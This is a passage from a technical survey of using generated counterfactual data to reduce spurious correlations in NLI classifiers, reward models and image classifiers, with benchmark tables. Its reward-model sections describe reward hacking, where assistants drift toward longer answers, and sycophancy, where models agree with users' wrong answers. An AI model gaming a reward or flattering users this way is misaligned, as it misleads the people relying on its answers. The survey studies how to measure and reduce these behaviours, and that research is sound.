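| SNLI-hard | 80.3% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| MNLI | 84.1% | 85.1% | 83.4% |
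| MNLI-hard | 75.9% | 78.6% | 79.2% |
| HANS | 54.4% | 62.6% | 67.7% |
| Average of seven adversarial tests | 71.2% | 74.3% | 75.4% |

Filtering the original pairs helped most on the difficult tests but lowered accuracy on ordinary ones. The largest gain was on HANS, which tests for reliance on word overlap, one of the listed features. The hard sets test for the hypothesis-only shortcut, which was also listed. Gains were uneven on the adversarial tests, which cover a wider range of weaknesses. On the stress test, training on the stricter dataset gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 69.2% for the original data.

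Wu and colleagues compared their data with product-of-experts training, which needs no new text. This method combines the main model's probabilities *p* with those of a deliberately biased model *b*, as softmax(log *p* + log *b*). The main model then gains little from examples that the biased model already gets right, so it learns mostly from the others. With the original SNLI data, this method reached 82.9% on SNLI-hard, about the same as the generated data, and the two together reached 84.5%. Generating data was therefore useful as an addition here but not clearly better than product-of-experts training, and it took about 59 hours on one graphics processor for each dataset.

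The benefit was smaller for stronger models. RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, gained 1.5 points on SNLI-hard and only 0.3 on MNLI-hard.

### Rewriting the examples with the most predictive word pairs

Later language models can follow written instructions, so a pipeline no longer needs to fine-tune its own generator. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used this to target particular word pairs in SNLI. He scored each word pair *w* for each label *l* by

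log(count(*w*, *l*)) × log(*P*(*l* | *w*) / *P*(*l*)).

All 1,784 hypotheses that contain "nobody is" are contradictions, so its score for contradiction is about log(1,784) × log(3) = 8.2. "In the" occurs 33,127 times, but only 42% of those hypotheses are contradictions, so its score is roughly 2.2. An older version of the measure multiplied by the count instead of its logarithm, which put "in the" at the top of the list.

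The pipeline takes examples containing the 20 highest-scoring word pairs and asks GPT-5-mini to change the premise as little as possible so that the label changes. The hypothesis, which contains the suspect words, stays the same. For example, if the hypothesis is "The boys are outside", the model can rewrite a premise about two boys on a trampoline so that they are indoors. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then judge each result, and the pipeline keeps it only if both approve. Because GPT-5-mini also wrote the text, it may overlook its own mistakes.

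Román Jaimes fine-tuned the ELECTRA-Small model on 14,631 original examples and their rewritten versions. In a second condition, he added an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs, newly sampled in each epoch. He measured consistency, the share of cases in which the model labels both the original and its rewritten version correctly.

| Training | Ordinary SNLI | Original and rewritten test pairs | Consistency |
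|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Then fine-tuned on originals and rewrites | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| The same, with ordinary SNLI mixed in | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Mixing in ordinary data recovered most of the lost accuracy without reducing consistency. But the test pairs came from the same pipeline and contain the same kinds of word pairs, so the 17.5-point gain may not hold for text from other sources.

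The rewriting also left a new pattern in the data. It turned entailments into contradictions, contradictions into entailments, and neutral pairs into one or the other, so no rewritten example is neutral. "Nobody is" now appears equally often with contradiction and entailment but still never with neutral. A model that saw only the hypothesis scored 49.3% on the test pairs, compared with 41.7% for always choosing the most common label. Adding a neutral rewrite of each example would presumably remove this cue.

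### Taking sentences apart and rebuilding them

*COBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) allows much larger changes. The method uses GPT-4o-mini to break a text into triples of subject, relation and object, so "I love In-N-Out" becomes (I, love, In-N-Out). It then alters some of the triples and has the language model write a new text from the result.

Jin and colleagues decide what to alter by training five classifiers on the original data and finding the five words in each text that matter most to each classifier. They treat words that most of the classifiers agree on as "principal" and the rest as spurious. In a review of a Nancy Drew film, for instance, BERT relied most on "Nancy", while two other models relied on "enjoyed". To reverse the label, the language model rewrites triples that contain principal words and keeps those that contain spurious words. The program shuffles the remaining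 triples, deletes a few and swaps gendered words.

The vote replaces a handwritten bias specification with the assumption that different models rely on different shortcuts. If most of the classifiers relied on "horror", CoBA would treat it as a principal word and could remove it from the positive version of a negative review, which would strengthen the correlation between "horror" and negative reviews. An engineer can add spurious words by hand, but must identify them first.

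The table compares CoBA with AutoCAD, an earlier program that also reverses labels, and AugGPT, which only paraphrases. The first three columns give BERT's accuracy, and the last gives the AUC for models trained on IMDb and tested on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews.

| Training data | IMDb | MNLI | IMDb reviews revised by people | IMDb to SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 91.5% | 82.4% | 52.3% | 0.632 |
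| With AutoCAD | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.1% | 0.801 |
| With AugGPT | 92.2% | 88.7% | – | 0.830 |
| With CoBA | 95.4% | 91.1% | 87.2% | 0.832 |

Some of these gains have little to do with removing shortcuts. AugGPT is not designed to break correlations, but it did as well as CoBA on SST-2. In a separate test on IMDb, rebuilding the text from unmodified triples gave 94.9%, only half a point below the full method. More varied wording may therefore explain much of the improvement.

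The baselines are another reason for caution. The gain of almost 35 points on reviews revised by people depends on a low starting point. BERT trained on original reviews scored 52.3% on these revised reviews, whereas Kaushik and colleagues measured 88.3% with 19,000 original reviews. On MNLI, CoBA's gain of 8.7 points is far larger than the one point that Wu and colleagues gained on the ordinary test set after nearly doubling the training data.

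CoBA reduced gender bias, which Jin and colleagues had named in advance. On StereoSet, a test where 50 means no preference for stereotypes, BERT's score fell from 58.6 to 51.4. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't evaluate in detail how accurately the language model takes texts apart and rebuilds them.

### Edits that change only some of the core features

Soon after the first human edits appeared, Huang, Liu and Bowman tested whether such edits improve training data in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020). Models trained with the edited SNLI pairs did no better on inference data from other sources than models trained with a similar number of ordinary pairs, and they were sometimes less robust to difficult examples. Huang and colleagues saw no obvious value in paying for edits as training data, assuming that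 editing an example takes workers about as long as writing one.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation. Suppose the premise describes a lady with two children who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something". An editor changes "eating" to "drinking", which makes the hypothesis a contradiction. The word "two" now appears once with each label, so it doesn't predict the label in these examples. But the number is also a core feature, since changing "two" to "three" would also contradict the premise. The same process that trains a model to ignore a film's genre can therefore train it to ignore the number of children.

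They formalize this with a linear model in which the label *y* is 1 or −1 and each feature equals *y* times a fixed mean plus random noise. An edit reverses the label and moves the edited features to the mean of the opposite class. Unedited features keep their values, so they have no correlation with the label across the original and the copy, and linear regression gives them a weight of zero. Ideally, editors change every core feature and only the spurious ones lose their weight, but any core features the editors miss also get a weight of zero.

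Whether the edits still help overall depends on *m*, the share of the core signal (measured by squared means) that the editors change. For a case where core and spurious features are equally informative, Joshi and He state that incomplete edits are worse than no edits if *m* is below about 0.77. From their definitions, we calculate a threshold of 0.5, because the squared error relative to the ideal model is 1/6 without edits and (1 − *m*)/(2(1 + *m*)) with them. The argument holds with either threshold, but with the lower one, less complete edits can still help.

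To test the idea on real text, Joshi and He sorted Kaushik and colleagues' SNLI edits by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on each type. They trained the baseline on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs.

| Training data | Test: word replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: phrase replaced | Test: number changed | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
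| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on replaced or inserted words raised accuracy on the same type of edit and lowered it on the other four. Replacing phrases transferred better, probably because this broad category overlaps with the others. Some scores varied by three to five points between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but the drop from 69.3% to 55.0% is well outside that range.

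The results were less negative on BoolQ, the set of yes/no questions. Training with replaced words improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested, raising it from 61.0% to 70.8% on changed numbers. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples belonged to the edited type, and the rest were ordinary questions. These may have kept the unedited core features useful, although Joshi and He didn't test this explanation.

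Collecting more edits of the same kind didn't solve the problem. On MNLI, models trained on the SNLI edits beat the baseline only with fewer than about 2,000 examples. The edits also helped less with a better pretrained model. They raised BERT's score from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

The edits also strengthened the link between negation and contradiction that crowdworkers' habits had helped to create in SNLI, so an even larger share of the hypotheses with "not" or "no" were contradictions. On MNLI examples that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. Kaushik and colleagues' instructions protected features that editors had no reason to change, such as genre, but didn't keep the editors' own habits from affecting the data.

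### More varied edits and edits aimed at a named bias

More varied edits may miss fewer core features. Joshi and He found that adding more types of edit improved accuracy on MNLI even when the number of examples stayed at 1,400. They suggest having a language model fill in different parts of a sentence and asking people to label the results.

*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) drops the requirement of minimal edits and lets a language model rewrite reviews more freely. In some settings, the resulting data improved sentiment classifiers more than the human edits did. *CORE* (2022) retrieves related text to guide each edit and reports gains on unfamiliar data for both sentiment classification and natural language inference. Its experiments include a control that adds the same number of ordinary examples instead of edits. The inference result matters more for this objection,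 because the human edits of film reviews had already transferred well to other domains.

Varied wording may still miss important cases. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) shows that a model may remain sensitive to the spurious feature when its training examples come from programs that guess the most likely context of a text before changing it. A language model that fills in unstated details with its most probable guess could cause the same problem, even if its edits are fluent.

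The other answer is to aim the edits at a named bias. Huang and colleagues suggest that experts could guide crowdworkers towards particular shortcuts. Román Jaimes's pipeline uses word pairs to target its edits. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model expresses each suspected shortcut as a true-or-false test that a program can run on any text, and another model then writes the edits. This test can check whether an edit preserved the suspected shortcut, but not whether the edits cover all the core features.

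Román Jaimes's results fit Joshi and He's objection. In his prompt, he suggests changing the subject, the action or the setting, and fine-tuning on the rewrites alone lowered the model's score on ordinary SNLI by 5.3 points. He attributes the drop to the model forgetting its earlier training, but the model could also have learned to ignore core features that the rewrites left unchanged. Mixing in ordinary pairs would help in either case. Training on some types of edit and testing on the others, as Joshi and He did, could distinguish between the two explanations, but neither he nor Jin and colleagues ran that test.

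## Training data for language models and their reward models

Unlike the texts in the previous section, an answer from a chat assistant has no single correct label, so developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then use the scores to train the assistant. If the preferred answers tend to be longer or contain more lists, the reward model can learn length or formatting as a shortcut, and the assistant then learns to write longer answers or use more lists.

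### How length becomes part of the score

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt *x* and two answers *y₁* and *y₂* with scores *r*, it sets the probability that people prefer the first answer to

*P*(*y₁* ≻ *y₂* | *x*) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y₁*) − *r*(*x*, *y₂*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted probability *P* of 50% of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average of −log *P* for the answers people chose. The data doesn't include people's reasons for their choices.

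In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out that if 80% of winning answers are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by always preferring the longer answer. If its only input is which answer is longer, it minimizes its average loss by scoring that answer 1.39 points higher, because σ(1.39) = 0.8, where σ is the logistic function. The loss is then 0.50, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

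In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A reward model that favors length consistently gives the longer of two equally good answers a higher score, so the assistant drifts towards longer answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. A penalty for moving too far from the original assistant slows the drift. Reward hacking can also happen without further training in best-of-*N* sampling, where a program generates *N* answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

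Collecting more comparisons doesn't necessarily help. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a spurious feature can gain weight, both of which persist with unlimited data from the same source. The feature may predict the winner directly, as length does above, or it may correlate with a core feature and take some of the weight that feature should have. The analysis covers direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

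### Rewriting rejected answers to show a named bias

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, start from a list of five suspected biases:

- length: more words without more substance
- structure: lists in place of prose
- jargon: unnecessary technical terms
- sycophancy: excessive agreement with the user
- vagueness: many general claims in place of a few specific ones

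For each bias, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to show more of the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions were GPT-4o rewrites. For a question about exercise, for instance, one version lists the benefits in a sentence and the other puts them in a numbered list.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For vagueness, the researchers judged the pairs themselves because the questions required specialist knowledge. The researchers compared these human judgments with the choices of four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preferences. The *skew* is how often a model gives the biased version the higher score. The *miscalibration* is how often its choice differs from the human majority.

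The reward models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. A model unaffected by jargon would choose it half the time, so on average these models didn't strongly favor jargon, but they didn't avoid it as people did. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators had chosen the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one answer had any, and the answer with a list in 65.5% of the pairs where only one had a list. A reward model could learn biases from such imbalances, but this comparison doesn't prove that these models did.

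To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues generated new training pairs:

1. Label the chosen and rejected answers in the original training data for the bias.
2. Select pairs in which neither answer shows it.
3. Have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to show the bias.
4. Train the reward model to prefer the original chosen answer to the rewritten one.

They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each bias, and added 250 ordinary examples for structure and for jargon. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, barely changed. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

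| Bias | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |

Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues explain this as overcorrection. Before the extra training, the reward models chose structured answers about as often as people did and sycophantic ones less often, so they didn't overvalue either feature. But in the generated pairs, the feature appears only in the losing answer, which makes it a sign of a bad answer rather than uninformative, as with the passive sentences added for HANS. Such pairs can help while the model overvalues the feature, but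 after that they push its choices away from people's.

Both intervals include zero, so the two increases could be due to chance. The mechanism is still plausible, and it suggests that structure should not have been on the list of biases, since people in this study liked answers with lists about as much as the models did. Whether sycophancy belongs on the list of biases depends on the model. When asked directly which answer was better, GPT-4o and two other language models chose the sycophantic version 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

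After training, the reward models chose long answers much less often, but their disagreement with people barely changed, so the skew alone doesn't show how well a model agrees with people. If a model and the human majority each chose the longer answer in 34 of 100 pairs, but never in the same pair, their skews would match, but they would disagree on 68 pairs. Some disagreement is unavoidable because people often disagreed with one another. On the length pairs, individual judgements matched the majority only 72% of the time, even after the researchers removed ties and fully split votes.

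### Recombining answers across prompts

Liu and colleagues avoid naming the biases by assuming that quality depends on how well an answer fits its prompt, whereas length, bold type and stock phrases such as "Sure, here is the response:" don't depend on the prompt at all. They call the latter context-free artifacts. Their method, robust reward model training (RRM), combines each prompt with the winning and losing answers to two other prompts and labels the new pairs by rule:

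- If only one of the answers was written for the prompt, it wins.
- If neither was written for the prompt, the pair is a tie.

A prompt with two answers of its own and four borrowed ones yields eight new pairs in which its own answer beats a borrowed one, and six ties between borrowed answers. Suppose again that the longer answer wins 80% of the original comparisons. It wins only half of the eight new pairs on average, because the borrowed answers come from the same collection as the prompt's own. Of the nine pairs with a winner, the longer answer therefore wins an average of 0.8 + 4 = 4.8, or 53%. The six ties are further evidence that length doesn't matter. The same reasoning applies to any artifact that doesn't depend on the prompt, even if nobody has identified it.

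The rules need no human labels, but they rely on the assumption that even the rejected answer to a prompt is better than an answer to a different question. This is usually true when a language model wrote both answers, each for its own prompt.

Liu and colleagues trained a reward model based on Gemma-2-9b-it, a small open language model, and RRM raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. When they used the reward models to train assistants, RRM raised the win rate on AlpacaEval-2, a test that adjusts for answer length, from 33.5% to 52.5%.

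However, at least one answer in every added pair is off-topic. A reward model could learn to ignore length in those pairs and still use it to choose between two answers that both fit the prompt, which is the choice it usually has to make. Liu and colleagues argue that the added data removes the causal influence of artifacts on the preference, but this holds for the model only if it scores both kinds of pair by the same rule.

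Sycophancy is also not a context-free artifact when it consists of agreeing with what the user has just said. If a program pairs "Yes, modern art is lazy" with a question about tax, the answer no longer agrees with anything the user said. RRM can make flattering phrases less informative, but it can't vary agreement with a user while keeping the answer on topic.

### Naming the qualities that should count

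Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, name the core features instead of the spurious ones. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, a 2026 paper, contrasts the two approaches: RRM weakens the influence of spurious attributes, and their method, CROME, strengthens the influence of the qualities that should count. CROME in fact does both:

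1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for an answer, such as factuality and relevance.
2. It rewrites answers to make one of these qualities better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
3. A program attaches pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, to an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
4. A reward model trained on the original data scores the new pairs. CROME keeps those it gets wrong or is unsure about.

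The ties compensate for a side effect of the rewriting. If a language model makes an answer clearer, it may also make it longer, and the new pair would then reward length as well as clarity. Under an unrelated question, neither version is useful, so the reward model learns to give them equal scores despite the difference in length. For a tie with a score difference of Δ, the loss is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

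It is lowest, at 0.69, when Δ = 0, and rises to 1.13 when the scores differ by two points in either direction.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for Bradley-Terry reward models based on Gemma-2-9B.

| Type of pair | Original data only | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Difficult chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
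| Average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

Most of CROME's lead over RRM came from the safety questions, though RRM did better on difficult chat. With a different type of reward model, which reads both answers together, CROME averaged 87.8% and RRM 82.5%.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested the reward models on reWordBench, which changes the wording or formatting of RewardBench pairs without changing their meaning. CROME did better than the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of change, but every model's accuracy fell on the altered pairs. In the versions that read both answers together, it fell by 19.8% for CROME and 21.5% for RRM. The small difference suggests that CROME is mainly better at ranking answers in general, and only modestly more robust to spurious features.

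The ties seem to matter, since a version trained without them did worse on both benchmarks than every version that had them. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best RewardBench score. On reWordBench, the best results came from rewriting a losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping its own style. Both answers in these ties fit the prompt, unlike those under unrelated questions, so this method avoids the gap in RRM. However, the rewritten answer may not be as good as the winner.

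CROME doesn't need a list of biases, but it depends on a language model to identify the right qualities and change one at a time. Gemini 2.0 Flash did this in the main experiments. When the smaller Gemma-3-27B did it instead, the version of CROME that reads both answers together still averaged 85.2%, compared with 82.5% for RRM. The theoretical guarantee assumes perfect edits, which improve one quality without changing the others.

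A program can also make a tie by changing a known spurious feature directly, for example by removing the bold type from an answer and labeling the two versions as equal. *DynaCF* (2026) changes surface features with fixed rules rather than a language model, which might alter the content. Moya and colleagues show that such ties vary greatly in value. In their model, the size of the training update from a tie is proportional to tanh(*m*/2), where *m* is the difference between the scores the trained model already gives the two versions. A difference of 0.1 gives 0.05 and a difference of 4 gives 0.96, so a tie between versions that score nearly the same has almost no effect. A tie can also increase reliance on the spurious features. Moya and colleagues found that selecting the ties with the largest score differences, or the largest estimated effect, reduced reliance about as much as random selection,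 with fewer ties. Someone must still specify which feature to change.

### Biases that remain in recent reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years and now select training data to reduce it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on the RewardBench2 benchmark. They used school mathematics questions, whose answers a program can check, and compared an incorrect answer with a correct one in two lengths, about 170 and 480 words.

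An older reward model based on DeBERTa scored correct answers above incorrect ones far more often when the correct answer was long than when it was short. Several newer models showed the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Fein and colleagues attribute this reversal to training data curated to remove the preference for length. The reversal is stronger evidence of overcorrection than the small changes for structure and sycophancy in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, because the length effect was statistically significant in every model and it was always clear which answer was correct. This data was curated and not necessarily generated, but a generator that always makes the long answer the rejected one could have the same effect.

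All five models also penalized expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues used only questions that the reward model already answered correctly, then added a suggestion from the user.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong user | Agrees with a correct user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
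| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Ideally, the first column would be 0% and the second 100%. Even the best model agreed with the user's wrong answer on nearly a quarter of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly.

Fein and colleagues reduced some biases without new training data. They estimated the direction in the model's internal representation that separates long answers from short ones and removed it, which narrowed the gap in accuracy between the two. The same approach failed for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong users also reduced agreement with correct ones. This suggests that training data meant to reduce sycophancy has to include both users who are right and users who are wrong.

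RRM doesn't fully remove even a simple artifact. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found that RRM slowed but didn't stop the spread of answers containing a planted keyword, and that answer quality also improved less. Recombining answers should make such a keyword uninformative, because it doesn't depend on the prompt.

### Data aimed directly at sycophancy

An early attempt to reduce sycophancy used generated data to train the language model directly, without a reward model. *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) turned examples from 17 existing datasets into true and false claims. For example, a film review labelled positive becomes the true claim that "this movie is great" is positive sentiment. A template then adds a user, often with impressive credentials, who agrees or disagrees with the claim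 at random. The correct answer depends only on the claim, so the user's opinion does not help predict it.

"Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models" filtered out claims that the model got wrong when no opinion was present. If a model can't distinguish true claims from false ones, it can't find a pattern in the correct answers, and it may learn to agree or disagree at random instead of ignoring the user's opinion. Without this filter, a model with 62 billion parameters behaved erratically after training. With it, the model's accuracy was close to perfect on a test where users endorsed false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446, although the training data contained no arithmetic.

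Every sum in that test was false, so a model that had learned only to disagree would also have scored perfectly. On questions of opinion, which have no correct answer, the trained models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, got worse on the sums and agreed with all the false ones. Wei and colleagues suspect that it had passed the filter mostly by guessing. These models are several generations old, but any model would have the same problem with claims it can't judge.

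*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to reinforcement learning. It adds a cue, such as "90% of people choose B", to multiple-choice questions. The cue points to the correct answer half the time and to a wrong answer otherwise, so following it is no better than guessing. The model gets a reward for a correct answer, a bonus for resisting a misleading cue and a penalty for following one. When the cue is right, the model gets no bonus for a correct answer but is penalized for a wrong one.

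The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B on 432 questions from subjects it wasn't trained on. The supervised model learned from written examples of correct reasoning about the same kind of cue.

| Test condition | Before training | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 77.0% | 82.0% | 84.4% |
| Majority opinion, right | 83.8% | 85.2% | 91.9% |
| Majority opinion, wrong | 70.1% | 80.5% | 83.3% |
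| Expert opinion, right | 82.5% | 85.9% | 87.9% |
| Expert opinion, wrong | 73.1% | 74.2% | 75.6% |
| Irrelevant information, favoring the right answer | 78.8% | 79.7% | 77.5% |
| Irrelevant information, favoring a wrong answer | 45.9% | 80.5% | 85.0% |
| Correct option listed first | 93.2% | 75.0% | 90.4% |
| Correct option listed second | 47.7% | 75.0% | 40.9% |

Training used only the majority cue, so the 39-point gain on misleading irrelevant information shows transfer to a bias that the data didn't vary. The gain against wrong expert opinions was only 2.5 points, close to the sampling error of about 2 points, and the preference for the first option became slightly stronger. Wang and colleagues argue that supervised training teaches a model to sound independent without reasoning independently. That fits the results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy without a cue fell from 84.3%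 to 52.1%. But the supervised version of Qwen3-4B gained almost as much on irrelevant information and had no preference for either position.

Wang and colleagues also trained a version of the model on data in which the majority cue was always wrong. After this training, the model kept its choice more often when a wrong cue was added (84.2% of questions, up from 63.6%) but less often when a right cue was added (71.2%, down from 90.4%). It had learned to oppose the majority instead of ignoring it. Reward models overcorrect in the same way when they are trained on pairs where the biased answer always loses.

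Balancing the cue doesn't completely rule out the model becoming contrarian, because the rewards aren't symmetrical. Let γ₁ be the size of the bonus and penalty for misleading cues, and γ₂ the penalty for a wrong answer when the cue is right. The reward formulas imply that a model guessing between two options earns γ₁ − γ₂/2 more on average by going against the cue than by following it. The cue is therefore neutral for a guessing model only if γ₂ is twice γ₁. In the experiments, accuracy also rose when the majority was right, so the model didn't seem to become contrarian. However, all the tests used multiple-choice questions and artificial cues, whereas users usually express their opinions to an assistant less directly, in open-ended conversation.

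## Finding biases that nobody listed

Bharadwaj and colleagues could generate training pairs to counter jargon and sycophancy because they had put both on a list of suspected biases. Several newer methods search for biases automatically. Lin and colleagues proved that inputs and labels alone can't identify them, so each method needs some other sign that a feature is suspicious. The sign may be a feature shared by a model's mistakes, a small cluster of similar images, a generator's tendency to produce the majority pattern, or a change in a model's output after someone edits one feature.

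### Putting a model's mistakes into words

If a classifier relies on a shortcut, its mistakes should have something in common. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) presents Bias-to-Text, which uses a keyword to describe what the mistakes share. A captioning model supplies candidate keywords, and a scoring model checks them. In this method, an attribute counts as a bias for a class if the classifier often misclassifies images of that class that have the attribute. For a classifier that fails on blond men, the keyword for the blond class would be "man".

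Such a keyword is convenient for generating data because it names what the training set has too little of. But the definition covers distribution shifts as well as spurious correlations. A classifier that fails on illustrations may need more of them in its training set even if it doesn't rely on a shortcut. Similarly, if a classifier often mistook very young waterbirds for landbirds, "chick" would count as a bias, although the difficulty would lie in the bird itself, not its surroundings.

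Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *ASPIRE*, use captions to decide what to edit, and then use the edits to find the shortcut:

1. Train an ERM model and take a random sample of the training images that it classifies correctly. Most of them should contain the spurious feature. (The paper's introduction mentions misclassified images, but the test in step 3 only makes sense for correctly classified ones.)
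2. Caption each image. GPT-4 extracts the objects and the background from the caption, leaving out the class itself, and suggests a contrasting background. For a dog sled, it might list "man", "dogs" and "snow", and suggest a desert.
3. Remove one object at a time or replace the background, and classify the edited image again.
4. If the prediction is now wrong, record the removed item as a suspect. Merge similar phrases and keep the three most frequent suspects for each class.
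5. Use the edited images to adapt Stable Diffusion by textual inversion, then generate new training images without the suspects.

On Waterbirds, this procedure identified "lake" for waterbirds and "forest" for landbirds. On Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes with strong spurious cues, it identified "woman", "sand" and "tree" for volleyballs, which few people would have listed in advance. It also identified "man" and "car" for seat belts, though whether a car is a spurious feature of a seat belt depends on what the classifier is for.

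The table shows worst-group accuracy with and without the generated images. SpuCo Dogs contains mostly small dogs indoors and big dogs outdoors. The second row shows the result of using a generator without removing any suspects.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCo Dogs | Hard ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.4% | 43.4% | 42.3% | 12.6% |
| ERM with untargeted generated images | 71.8% | 36.2% | 39.6% | 10.7% |
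| ERM with ASPIRE | 78.7% | 50.5% | 51.6% | 50.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 63.5% |
| Just Train Twice with ASPIRE | 90.2% | 85.7% | 75.5% | 65.2% |

Untargeted images made the problem worse because the generator repeated the correlations in its training data. ASPIRE helped on all four datasets, but Just Train Twice gained more by repeating real images, and adding ASPIRE to it brought only 1.7 to 4.6 points. ASPIRE improved ERM most on Hard ImageNet. Ghosh and colleagues state that the Hard ImageNet training set has no images without the spurious features, which would explain why new images helped so much. But Just Train Twice reached 63.5% there and can only repeat existing images, so the training set may contain some images without those features.

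Generating new images also worked better than using the edited ones directly. Without the generation step, worst-group accuracy averaged over the datasets fell from 71.8% to 65.8%.

### Rare clusters as stand-ins for groups

SAGE, the method of Luo and colleagues, clusters the images within each class by how a pretrained network represents them, without using captions or mistakes. It relies on the assumption that conspicuous spurious features shape these representations, so that pictures with similar surroundings end up close together. SAGE adds a new word to Stable Diffusion's vocabulary for each cluster, then fine-tunes the generator with prompts that combine the class name and the cluster's word. Nobody needs to know what the word means, because the generator learns it from the images.

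The program then generates more images for the smaller clusters, in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of real images in the cluster. If three clusters contain 900, 90 and 10 images, they receive about 1%, 10% and 89% of the generated images. The result depends heavily on how the program divides the data. If it had split the 90 images into nine clusters of ten, those nine would receive 90% in total and the original cluster of ten only 10%. To reduce this problem, SAGE merges clusters whose learned words are nearly the same before it calculates the shares.

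Luo and colleagues add as many generated images as there are real ones and train with ERM. They then refit the last layer on a second generated set, which has the same number of images from each merged cluster. The table compares worst-group accuracies. MaskTune hides the parts of an image that a trained model relied on most, then trains the model further. DISC looks for concepts whose relationship to the label is unstable and intervenes on the training data to reduce their influence.

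| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskTune | none | 86.4% | 78.0% | 66.3% |
| DISC | none | 88.7% | – | 73.5% |
| SAGE | none | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| DFR | validation images | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |

On Waterbirds, SAGE's lead over DISC is within the sampling error of about one point. Its leads over DISC are larger on CelebA (7.7 points) and MetaShift (5.6 points). DFR does better than SAGE on Waterbirds and CelebA.

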